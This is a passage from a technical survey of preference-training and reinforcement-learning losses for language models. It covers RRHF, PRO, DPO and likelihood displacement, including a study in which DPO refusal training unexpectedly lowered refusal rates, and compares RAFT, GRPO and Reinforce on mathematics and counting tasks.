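| Same weights, hinge | −0.6 | +0.4 | 29% |
| Same weights, hinge with a margin of 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 inside the margin, +0.4 beyond it | 12% |
| Same weights, logistic loss | −0.6 to −0.1 | −0.1 to +0.4 | 17% |
| Likelihood on the good response only, hinge | −1 | 0 | Approaches 0% |

The hinge doesn't change the final result here. It makes the policy rank the responses correctly sooner, but the likelihood weights would have produced that ranking anyway, and they alone determine how the policy changes afterwards. The hinge does affect the final result when the weights favour the bad response. If the same mistake appears in five samples, its total weight is 2, and likelihood training alone would bring its probability to 67%. The hinge lowers this to 50%, where the policy fluctuates around a tie.

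A margin keeps the hinge active until the good response's log-probability exceeds the bad one's by a set amount. With a margin of 2, the good response must be about 7.4 times as probable as the bad one. The likelihood term repeatedly pulls the policy back inside the margin and the hinge pushes it out again, which requires the hinge to be active on about 23% of steps. Yuan and colleagues left margins out of RRHF because it worked well without them and tuning them took time.

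The logistic loss, −log σ(s_good − s_bad) with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), replaces the switch with a gradual change. It pushes the bad response down with strength σ(s_bad − s_good), which is 0.5 at a tie and shrinks as s_good − s_bad grows, but never reaches zero. With a likelihood weight of 0.4, the bad response's net weight turns positive once the good response is 1.5 times as probable. The remaining push still lowers the bad response's final share from 29% to 17%, so the logistic loss reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

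If only the best response gets the likelihood term, the net weight on the bad response is negative or zero. In the two-response model, the ranking term is then unnecessary, because raising the probability of the good response always lowers that of the bad one. In a real language model, training on a good response can also make similar bad ones more likely, and the ranking term can counteract that.

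Length normalisation can make the conflict worse. In RRHF's published formula, the ranking score averages over tokens while the likelihood term sums over them. For a response of 50 tokens, each misordered pair therefore lowers the weight on each token by only 1/50, or 0.02. If the response also had a likelihood weight of 0.4, one misordered pair would leave a net weight of +0.38, and training would push its probability down only if the model ranked it above more than 20 better responses. RRHF avoids this because its low-scored responses have no likelihood weight, but anyone adding its ranking loss to a weighted objective should put both terms on the same scale.

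Weighting pairs instead of single responses also avoids the change of sign. *WPO* (Weighted Preference Optimization) gives each DPO pair a weight that depends on the current policy. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that this changes how much each pair contributes but keeps DPO's objective of separating the two responses. A pair weight of 0.4 shrinks both pushes to 40% of their size, and the push on the bad response stays negative.

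A listwise loss can combine weights and ranking in a single target. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) gives each response a target share and trains the policy's relative probabilities to match it. The push on a response's score is its target share minus its current share. If a poor response has a target of 10%, the push is −0.2 when its current share is 30% and +0.05 when its share is 5%. The push still changes sign, but at a level the developer chose. If the target is zero, the response is pushed down throughout training.

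### When an explicit push away from bad responses helps

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared losses that lower the probability of bad responses with losses that don't, on tasks ranging from toy problems to full preference datasets. They found that lowering this probability helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses.

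Their synthetic length tasks show this most directly. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the ideal response was far from the model's usual output. DPO shortened responses much more than reward-weighted regression or fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. In another task, the best response was of average length, which the model already tended to write, and all the methods did about equally well.

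This comparison does not isolate the effect of lowering the probability of bad responses, because DPO also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in other ways. Tajwar and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a toy problem with sequences of ten tokens. They trained on the best of several sampled responses, then added a term that lowered the probability of dispreferred ones. The extra term improved the results substantially and closed the gap with IPO, a method related to DPO.

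DPO also improved the reward more than fine-tuning on preferred responses did on ordinary preference data, both for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm and for a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the probability of the dispreferred ones too, even though the model was not trained on them. The two responses in a pair often share much of their wording and content, so training the model on one partly teaches it the other. A ranking term trains the model to widen the gap between their probabilities, though DPO can do this while lowering the preferred response's probability as well.

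In Tajwar and colleagues' theory, such methods give the preferred response a weight of c₁ and the dispreferred one a weight of −c₂, where neither c₁ nor c₂ is negative. They prove that pushing down the dispreferred response also makes the preferred one more probable if, on average, the gradients of the two responses do not point in similar directions. Near-identical responses are likely to break this condition. Adding a likelihood weight of 0.4 to the dispreferred response breaks the assumption about c₂, which becomes negative whenever the ranking push falls below 0.4.

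Sampling fresh responses gave a separate benefit. On the length tasks where the ideal response was far from the starting model's output, DPO on pairs from the current policy outperformed both offline DPO and on-policy methods that only imitated good responses. Fresh samples are close to the model's current behaviour, and penalising the rejected ones moves probability between them quickly.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger model, Llama 2 70B, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned it on human-written examples. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them itself from 0 to 5. They either trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, or added only responses with a perfect score to the supervised data. They used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with one trained only on the human-written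 examples.

| Training on the model's own responses | Amount of data | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on best and worst responses | 3,964 pairs | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuning on perfect scores only | 11,254 responses | 29% | 30% |

The positive-only method gained nothing despite having nearly three times as many examples as the DPO run had pairs. Yuan, Pang and colleagues also varied how heavily they mixed in the new responses, but no setting helped. A model already gives fairly high probability to much of what it samples, so training it to imitate those responses may change it very little.

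The two methods differed in more than whether they penalised low-scored responses, though. DPO compared responses to the same prompt, while the positive-only method kept every response with a perfect score, even if the alternatives were just as good or better. If the model gave perfect scores too freely, this filter would select poorly. Training only on the best response to each prompt would have separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of selection. The DPO model's responses were also longer, averaging 1,552 compared with 1,092 before DPO, and judges often favour length. Blind human comparisons on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4, but the researchers did the judging, and longer answers could have influenced them too.

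### Weighting pairs by the reward gap

PRO's idea that larger reward gaps deserve larger penalties has a statistical basis. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model of preferences, people choose the higher-scored response with probability σ(gap), which is 88% for a reward gap of 2 but only 52% for a gap of 0.1. People's choices between responses with a small gap are therefore nearly random, but a strict ranking loss treats the order of these pairs as certain.

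Standard DPO ignores the size of the reward gap between the two responses in a pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the weight on each pair as σ(−m), where m measures how far the policy has separated the two responses since training began. Every pair starts at m = 0, so its initial weight is 0.5 whether the reward gap is tiny or large, as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) also notes.

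A developer can put the gap into a logistic loss in at least three ways: multiply the whole loss by the gap; multiply the score difference inside the loss by the gap, as PRO does for pairs; or subtract a target margin from that difference. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form of the last option as −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ), where r_w and r_l are the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses and γ is the margin. The table compares how strongly each option pushes the two scores apart for a small gap of 0.5 and a large gap of 2, with γ equal to the gap.

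| Use of the gap | Small gap, scores tied | Large gap, scores tied | Small gap, good response ahead by 2 | Large gap, good response ahead by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Multiply the loss | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Multiply the score difference | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Subtract as a margin | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the score difference by the reward gap gives large-gap pairs stronger updates only at first. Once the policy separates the responses in both kinds of pair well, small-gap pairs get the stronger updates. Multiplying the loss favours large-gap pairs to the same degree throughout, and a margin keeps updating them long after the updates from small-gap pairs have become negligible. PRO averages its scores over tokens, so a score difference of 2 would be unusual and the reversal may rarely occur.

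Recent experiments mostly select pairs by their gap instead of weighting them. After excluding near-ties, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained vision-language models on the pairs with the largest gaps, random pairs or the pairs with the smallest gaps, and the average scores were 61.01, 60.76 and 59.96 respectively. Choosing the largest gaps was only 0.25 points better than choosing at random, consistent with the small effect in PRO's ablation.

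Training on near-ties seems to do harm. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compared training image generators on all six pairs among four scored images with training on only the pair with the largest or smallest score gap. Large-gap pairs gave a stronger training signal, while small-gap pairs made the results worse. Requiring a minimum gap may therefore capture much of the benefit, though evidence from image models may not carry over to text.

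In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap in rubric scores from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. It also meant that more of the preferred responses came from a teacher model. Comparing thresholds therefore mixes the effect of the gap with the effects of less data and a different source of responses. Weighting all the pairs would keep the data the same, but the unreliable pairs would stay in training at a lower weight.

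*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) weights pairs in the opposite direction to PRO. It increases the training signal from small-gap pairs and reduces it for large-gap ones, on the grounds that the model learns little from easy pairs and can become overconfident. Whether this is better than PRO's approach depends on why a gap is small. If an accurate scorer has found a subtle difference between two good responses, the model could learn something from the extra weight that it can't learn from easy pairs, but if the scorer is noisy, the extra weight amplifies its mistakes. The reward model in the RRHF experiments agreed with human labels on only 68% of test pairs, so favouring small gaps would be risky with a scorer like that.

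Other methods try not to rely on the size of the gap. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and requires the policy to separate the stronger pair by at least as much as the weaker one. One variant of LiPO, a listwise extension of DPO, weights pairs by their positions in the ranking, according to *PerPO* (2025). *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) replaces the pairwise model with statistical models of ranked choices, which include DPO as a special case, and reports better alignment from using the ranking directly. *ξ-DPO* (2026) trains towards a set separation between the two responses, so the loss does not reward an ever larger gap.

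## Preference training that lowered refusal rates

Likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses during preference training, can undo the behaviour a developer is trying to reinforce. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO with the sole aim of making two chat models refuse harmful requests, but afterwards the models refused them far less often.

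### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on human preferences. The policy should earn a high average reward, minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from a reference model. For a reward r, the ideal policy reweights the reference model's responses:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

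Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l, it is

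L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The reference model is usually the model at the start of training, so each log ratio measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since then. The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios. The table gives invented examples of these changes, with β set to 0.1.

| Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, dispreferred | Difference times β | Loss |
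|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.05 |
| −10 | −40 | 3 | 0.05 |
| −60 | −90 | 3 | 0.05 |

The last three rows have the same loss, although a fall of 10 already makes the preferred response about 22,000 times less probable.

DPO gives equal weight to raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. The preferred response therefore becomes less likely only when lowering the rejected response, or training on other pairs, reduces its probability by more than DPO's direct effort to raise it increases it.

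### Refusal training on a model's own responses

Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. They kept 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and used 85% of those for training. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal ranked above a response that complied. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one.

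After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often gives up some refusals for helpfulness, but this training had no helpfulness objective.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. In both responses, Llama declined in a sentence and offered other help, but after training it wrote the email. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another and gives it no example of the behaviour to avoid. The reward model's choices did not cause the drop in refusals, since breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

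The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. IPO, the related method that Tajwar and colleagues tested, produced even larger falls. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two compliant answers. Training on each group lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

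### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

The same failure appears with single-token responses. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked whether they would say it. They first used supervised fine-tuning on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the dispreferred one. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

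This could not happen if training moved each token's logit independently. DPO would then raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave the others alone, so "No" would gain probability. The cause is that tokens share parameters. A language model summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, W. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO shifts the hidden embedding towards W_No − W_Never, which changes every token's logit:

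change in logit of v ∝ W_v · (W_No − W_Never)

Suppose the vectors for the three answers differ in only one number, which is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +0.5, which points towards "Yes". The table shows what happens if training moves the hidden embedding by 2 in that direction.

| Answer | Number | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
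|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | +2 | 5% | 76% |
| No | −1 | −2 | 80% | 22% |
| Never | −1.5 | −3 | 15% | 2% |

"No" is now over 14 times as probable as "Never", up from about 5 times, so the DPO loss has improved. The subtraction mostly cancels the negative meaning the two words share, leaving the extra negativity of "Never". Moving away from that extra negativity favours "Yes".

Real vectors have many more dimensions, and training also changes the token vectors, which helps raise the probability of "No". Still, in all six combinations of model and token pair that Razin and colleagues measured, most of the difference vector was at right angles to the preferred token's vector. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along the vector for "No" had length 0.16 and the part at right angles to it had length 3.14.

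The rise in "Yes" was brief. After five steps, "Yes" was among the three fastest-growing tokens in all eight stable OLMo runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and a variant of "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. In the other two models, tokens with the wrong meaning reached the top three in only one or two runs per model, and the preferred token itself usually gained the most. The fall from 0.85 to 0.01 is the largest drop between any two steps, not the net change over training.

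It is unclear whether refusals would recover in the same way. Training lasted only about 12 updates (one epoch on about 370 pairs in batches of 32), but the learning rate was 50 times higher than in the single-token runs.

### Finding the pairs that cause the damage

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings of the two texts also matter. Razin and colleagues turned this into a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

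CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The first term estimates how much penalising the dispreferred response lowers the preferred response's probability, and the second estimates how much training on the preferred response raises it. If H_w is (3, 4), a similar dispreferred response with H_l = (3, 5) gives a score of 29 − 25 = 4, and an unrelated one with H_l = (4, −3) gives 0 − 25 = −25. The score is a practical way to check the condition in Tajwar and colleagues' theory that the two responses' gradients should not point in similar directions. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

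To test the score, Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm at five levels of similarity and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score exactly matched ranking them by how far the log-probabilities of the preferred responses fell. These fell severely for the highest-scoring pairs and rose for the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls, so comparing the wording of two responses is a poor substitute for comparing the model's representations of them.

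The raw score depends partly on response length. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred response tends to increase the score. One low-scoring pair matched a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token non-answer. Keeping only such pairs would teach the model to write longer responses, so Razin and colleagues divided by the lengths before filtering with the score.

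Scoring each pair separately also misses interactions between pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update on one pair changes the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, and suggests this as another cause of likelihood displacement.

### The squeezing effect during DPO

Ren and Sutherland explain the loss of probability differently. In their account, the damage is greatest when the dispreferred response was already unlikely. The earlier four-token example illustrates this. A, B, C and D start at 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a penalty of −1 on D, the least likely, changes them to roughly 0.58, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.01. D loses less than 0.04, but A gains almost 0.08, more than half of it from B and C, which the penalty did not target. When the model is already confident in one token, as language models often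 are, every other token loses probability.

In DPO, the upward push on the preferred response can cancel this effect where both responses have the same preceding text. Once they diverge, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, so the cancellation weakens.

Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from fixed preference datasets. The preferred and dispreferred responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text all became less likely as training continued. Ren and Sutherland also recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice at each word of the preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90. They suggest that this concentration of probability on the top choices under DPO could explain why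 some models start repeating phrases.

The similarity between the paired responses explains the fall in refusals better than the squeezing effect does. The dispreferred responses were the model's own samples, so they were not especially unlikely, and the model usually refused. Squeezing alone should therefore have concentrated probability on refusals. Both mechanisms could still operate in the same training run.

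*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in vision-language models too, and attributes it to easy negatives, dispreferred responses that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. DPO reduces the weight on pairs that contain them, but often not by enough.

Ren and Sutherland's own remedy is to make the dispreferred responses more likely before penalising them. They fine-tuned a model on both responses in each pair for two epochs, then ran DPO as usual. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred this model's answers to those of a model fine-tuned only on the preferred responses before DPO.

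| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training the model to imitate the worse responses did slight harm at first and helped only after DPO penalised them. This makes sense for ordinary chat data, where both responses in a pair are often reasonable. If the worse responses are harmful, imitating them first would teach the model behaviour that DPO then has to remove.

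### Protecting the preferred response

Razin and colleagues compared several ways to prevent the fall in refusals. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses on the training data.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO plus a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
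| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the likelihood term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

The likelihood term adds −λ log π(y_w | x) to the loss. Razin and colleagues tried coefficients λ of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts: 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. These are large relative to DPO's initial push on each response, which has a strength of only 0.05 when β is 0.1. If both terms sum over tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 triples the initial push on the preferred response, and a coefficient of 1 multiplies it by 21. Gemma's training was therefore mostly supervised fine-tuning, with a small penalty on the dispreferred response.

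This may also explain why the likelihood term helped less than filtering. When neither response in a pair was a refusal, the preferred one was a harmful answer, and the likelihood term trained the model to imitate it. Filtering removed most of these pairs, because two compliant answers tend to be as similar to each other as two refusals are.

Filtering raised the refusal rate even though the preferred refusals still lost a lot of probability, which presumably went to other refusals. A falling log-probability for the preferred responses is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show whether the model has become less safe. Developers can check this by sampling responses during training and counting the refusals.

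The filter was also very strict, keeping only 5% of the training data. That is fewer than 20 pairs, less than one full batch, so the filtered model received far less training than the others. Less training could explain a smaller fall in refusals, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Where a judge model has already labelled the refusals, a simpler filter would keep only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. The human-labelled pairs had this form, and DPO on them raised the probability of the preferred responses without any filtering.

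DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less probable than under the reference model. It subtracts a multiple of that fall from the difference inside the loss. In the earlier example, the preferred response fell by 10 and the dispreferred one by 40, a difference of 30. With a multiple of 3, the penalty is also 30, so the loss no longer improves. An ordinary likelihood term, by contrast, pushes up the preferred response's probability whether or not it has fallen.

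### How the remedies compare in later work

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) supports the link between similar responses and likelihood displacement more clearly than it supports discarding similar pairs. It still treats displacement as a critical problem, but it keeps the similar pairs and uses them as comparison signals about the direction of improvement, instead of training on them directly with the DPO loss.

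*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against dropping difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, presents the training data in a planned order. On Llama-3-8B trained with UltraFeedback, MixDPO consistently outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term. UltraFeedback is general chat data, where two similar responses may still differ in some way worth learning. The case for discarding pairs is stronger when both responses are near-identical refusals, because the model has much less to learn from them.

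*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss itself, replacing the measure of distance from the reference model used in DPO's derivation with one chosen to resist displacement. The new method, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. The main experiments used a single model and dataset. The paper proves that its condition on the distance measure is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

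*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's implicit reward, which is not normalised and does not fully account for responses outside the training pairs. The paper adds a regularisation term to correct this. It also notes that DPO improves a model's responses despite causing displacement. Razin and colleagues likewise expect displacement to be harmless in much ordinary preference training, where probability often moves to responses that are just as good.

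*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push towards preferred responses from its push away from dispreferred ones. It finds that the push away shapes the model's behaviour outside the training distribution later in training, and may contribute to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in generalising to new prompts. If the likelihood term that protects preferred responses is heavy enough to outweigh the penalty, as Gemma's needed to be, the model might lose some of that advantage.

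## Keeping only correct answers or also penalising wrong ones

A verifier can label every answer to a mathematics problem right or wrong, so researchers can measure what the wrong answers contribute by training one model only on its correct answers and another that is also penalised for its wrong ones. The two methods nearly tied in one such comparison on standard mathematics benchmarks, but in another, on a small counting task, the method with penalties scored more than ten points higher.

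### A near tie on three mathematics benchmarks

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. In each round, the current policy generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems, and a verifier gave +1 to correct responses and −1 to wrong ones.

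RAFT trained on the correct responses only. RAFT++ did the same but added importance ratios and clipping, as in GRPO. Reinforce, the classical policy-gradient method, weighted each response by its raw reward, without a baseline. Reinforce-Rej, a variant Xiong and colleagues introduced, also dropped every problem on which all four responses succeeded or all four failed. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, from 16 sampled responses per problem.

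| Method | Weight on a wrong response | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 0 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 0 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Negative, or 0 if all four fail | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | −1, or 0 if all four fail | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++, which trains only on correct responses, came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. Reinforce, which penalises every wrong response, scored below RAFT++ on both models. On Llama it also scored below plain RAFT, which discards wrong responses too.

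Adding importance ratios and clipping to RAFT raised its score on Qwen by 3.8 points, closing nearly all of the gap with GRPO. The clipping was essential, because RAFT with importance ratios alone did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suggest that ratios far from 1 are rare but cause very large updates.

The near tie is less surprising because, as shown earlier, subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged when the responses are on-policy. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, subtracting that success rate turns rejection sampling's weights of 1 and 0 into 0.75 and −0.25. With on-policy responses, discarding and penalising therefore move the policy in the same direction on average for any one problem, and the penalties mainly reduce the noise. GRPO also changes how much each problem counts, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

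### Prompts on which every response fails

When all the responses to a problem are wrong, GRPO ignores them because every advantage is zero, while Reinforce gives each one a weight of −1. The Reinforce update therefore pushes the policy away from all of these responses without favouring any particular alternative.

If the model can't solve the problem at all, every possible response scores −1 and the expected change in each logit is zero, so these penalties have no useful effect on average. Any single update still lowers the probability of the responses the model happened to sample.

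Small groups of responses often contain no correct answer. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the chance of this as (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the problem and G is the number of responses in the group.

| Success rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
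| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Before training, Llama solved 13.1% of the benchmark problems on average. At that success rate, four attempts at a problem would all fail 57% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues trained Llama with Reinforce, removing different kinds of problems in different runs. Removing problems whose four responses were all wrong raised the training reward substantially, while removing those whose four responses were all correct did little. Removing both kinds gave slightly more reward and steadier training. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation as well added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's gain over Reinforce comes mostly from ignoring the problems on which every response failed.

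One of the paper's variants complicates this conclusion. Subtracting each problem's mean reward also gives all-wrong problems a weight of zero, yet it did not raise the reward and moved the policy further from the starting model. If ignoring those problems were enough, this variant should have improved too. The ablation also covers only one model and reports training reward. Only Reinforce-Rej, the variant that removes both all-wrong and all-correct problems, has benchmark scores. It beat Reinforce by 2.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. There is fairly good evidence that indiscriminate penalties on all-wrong problems do harm, but weaker evidence that avoiding them explains all of GRPO's advantage.

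If training ignores these problems, the model may never learn to solve them. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, attributes most all-wrong groups to small samples. On one set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 26.5% of the time on a single attempt but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. The paper's method therefore devotes more of its samples to hard problems. One version keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct responses, so that a group that would have been uninformative contains both right and wrong answers to compare.

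*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) keeps groups in which every response is wrong and penalises each response according to the model's confidence in it. The paper reports improvements over GRPO on Llama and Qwen models. These groups may therefore be usable, even though the uniform penalty in Reinforce was harmful.

### How positive-only training narrows the policy

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this drop in entropy. A low-entropy policy produces similar solutions each time, so it generates fewer new ones to learn from.

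Chance can produce this narrowing even when the model makes no mistakes, as in the earlier example of two equally good levers. If a policy uses two equally good methods half the time each, four correct responses split unevenly between them in 62.5% of groups. Positive-only training then favours whichever method was more common in the group, and nothing pulls the policy back towards an even split. GRPO gives all four responses a weight of zero, so it does not change the split.

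This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that entropy was steadier after they removed both the all-correct and the all-wrong problems from Reinforce. It can't be the only cause, though, because in a later experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, described below, entropy still fell during positive-only training without the all-correct problems.

Changing the clipping range can slow the loss of entropy without penalising wrong answers. The standard range stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% within a batch. A token at 1% can reach only about 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% in RAFT++ on Llama, which lets rare tokens grow more. Entropy stabilised, and the model's reward was higher late in training.

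### A ten-point gap on a counting task

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger advantage for GRPO. Each problem gives a range of integers and several steps to apply to it, such as keeping the even numbers, squaring them and reporting the median. A program computes the exact answer. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

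The main comparison used 73 curated problems that the untrained model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. For rejection sampling, the untrained model wrote 192 responses to each problem and was then trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO generated new responses at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry searched over learning rates and training lengths for the rejection sampling baseline but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain the result.

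The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always picks its most likely next token, averaged over three seeds.

| Training on the curated problems | Times the responses were refreshed | Uses wrong responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No | 67.3% |
| Rejection sampling, one draw | None after the first draw | No | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | Twice after the first draw | No | 70.1% |
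| GRPO | At every step | Yes | 77.8% |

GRPO beat rejection sampling by 10.9 points, and by at least 10 with every seed. GRPO had more responses, 19,200 compared with 14,016, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other problem sets where the number of responses matched. GRPO's responses were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counts as a wrong answer. Chaudhry found that GRPO still led by 7.8 points on the curated problems after counting every cut-off answer from rejection sampling as right and every one from GRPO as wrong.

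Rejection sampling raised the model's accuracy on randomly sampled responses from 42.5% to 51.2% and made it stop more reliably before the length limit. But a control that rewarded any complete answer in the right format, correct or not, reached 60.3% on the same measure. Better formatting could therefore account for all of rejection sampling's improvement.

### Why the two results differ

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT trained on new responses in every round and drew on a very large pool of problems. Chaudhry's main baseline reused the untrained model's responses to at most 100 problems. The argument that discarding and penalising have the same average effect requires on-policy responses, so it applies much better to Xiong and colleagues' comparison than to Chaudhry's. *DeepSeekMath* had already found that, late in training, rejection sampling works better with fresh samples.

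A single draw also fixes the balance between easy and hard problems. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard for the untrained model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses kept for training, or about 18 per hard problem compared with 112 for each of the others. If the model's success rate on a hard problem later rises from 9% to 45%, a fresh draw would contain five times as many correct solutions to it, but the old dataset would not change.

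GRPO corrects this imbalance within each group. If one problem has one correct response out of eight and another has seven, rejection sampling gives the second problem seven times as much weight. Under GRPO, the first problem's correct response gets a weight of 2.65 and the second's seven correct responses get 0.38 each, so both problems have a total positive weight of 2.65. A rejection-sampling method could achieve the same balance without penalising wrong responses, by limiting or reweighting the responses to each problem.

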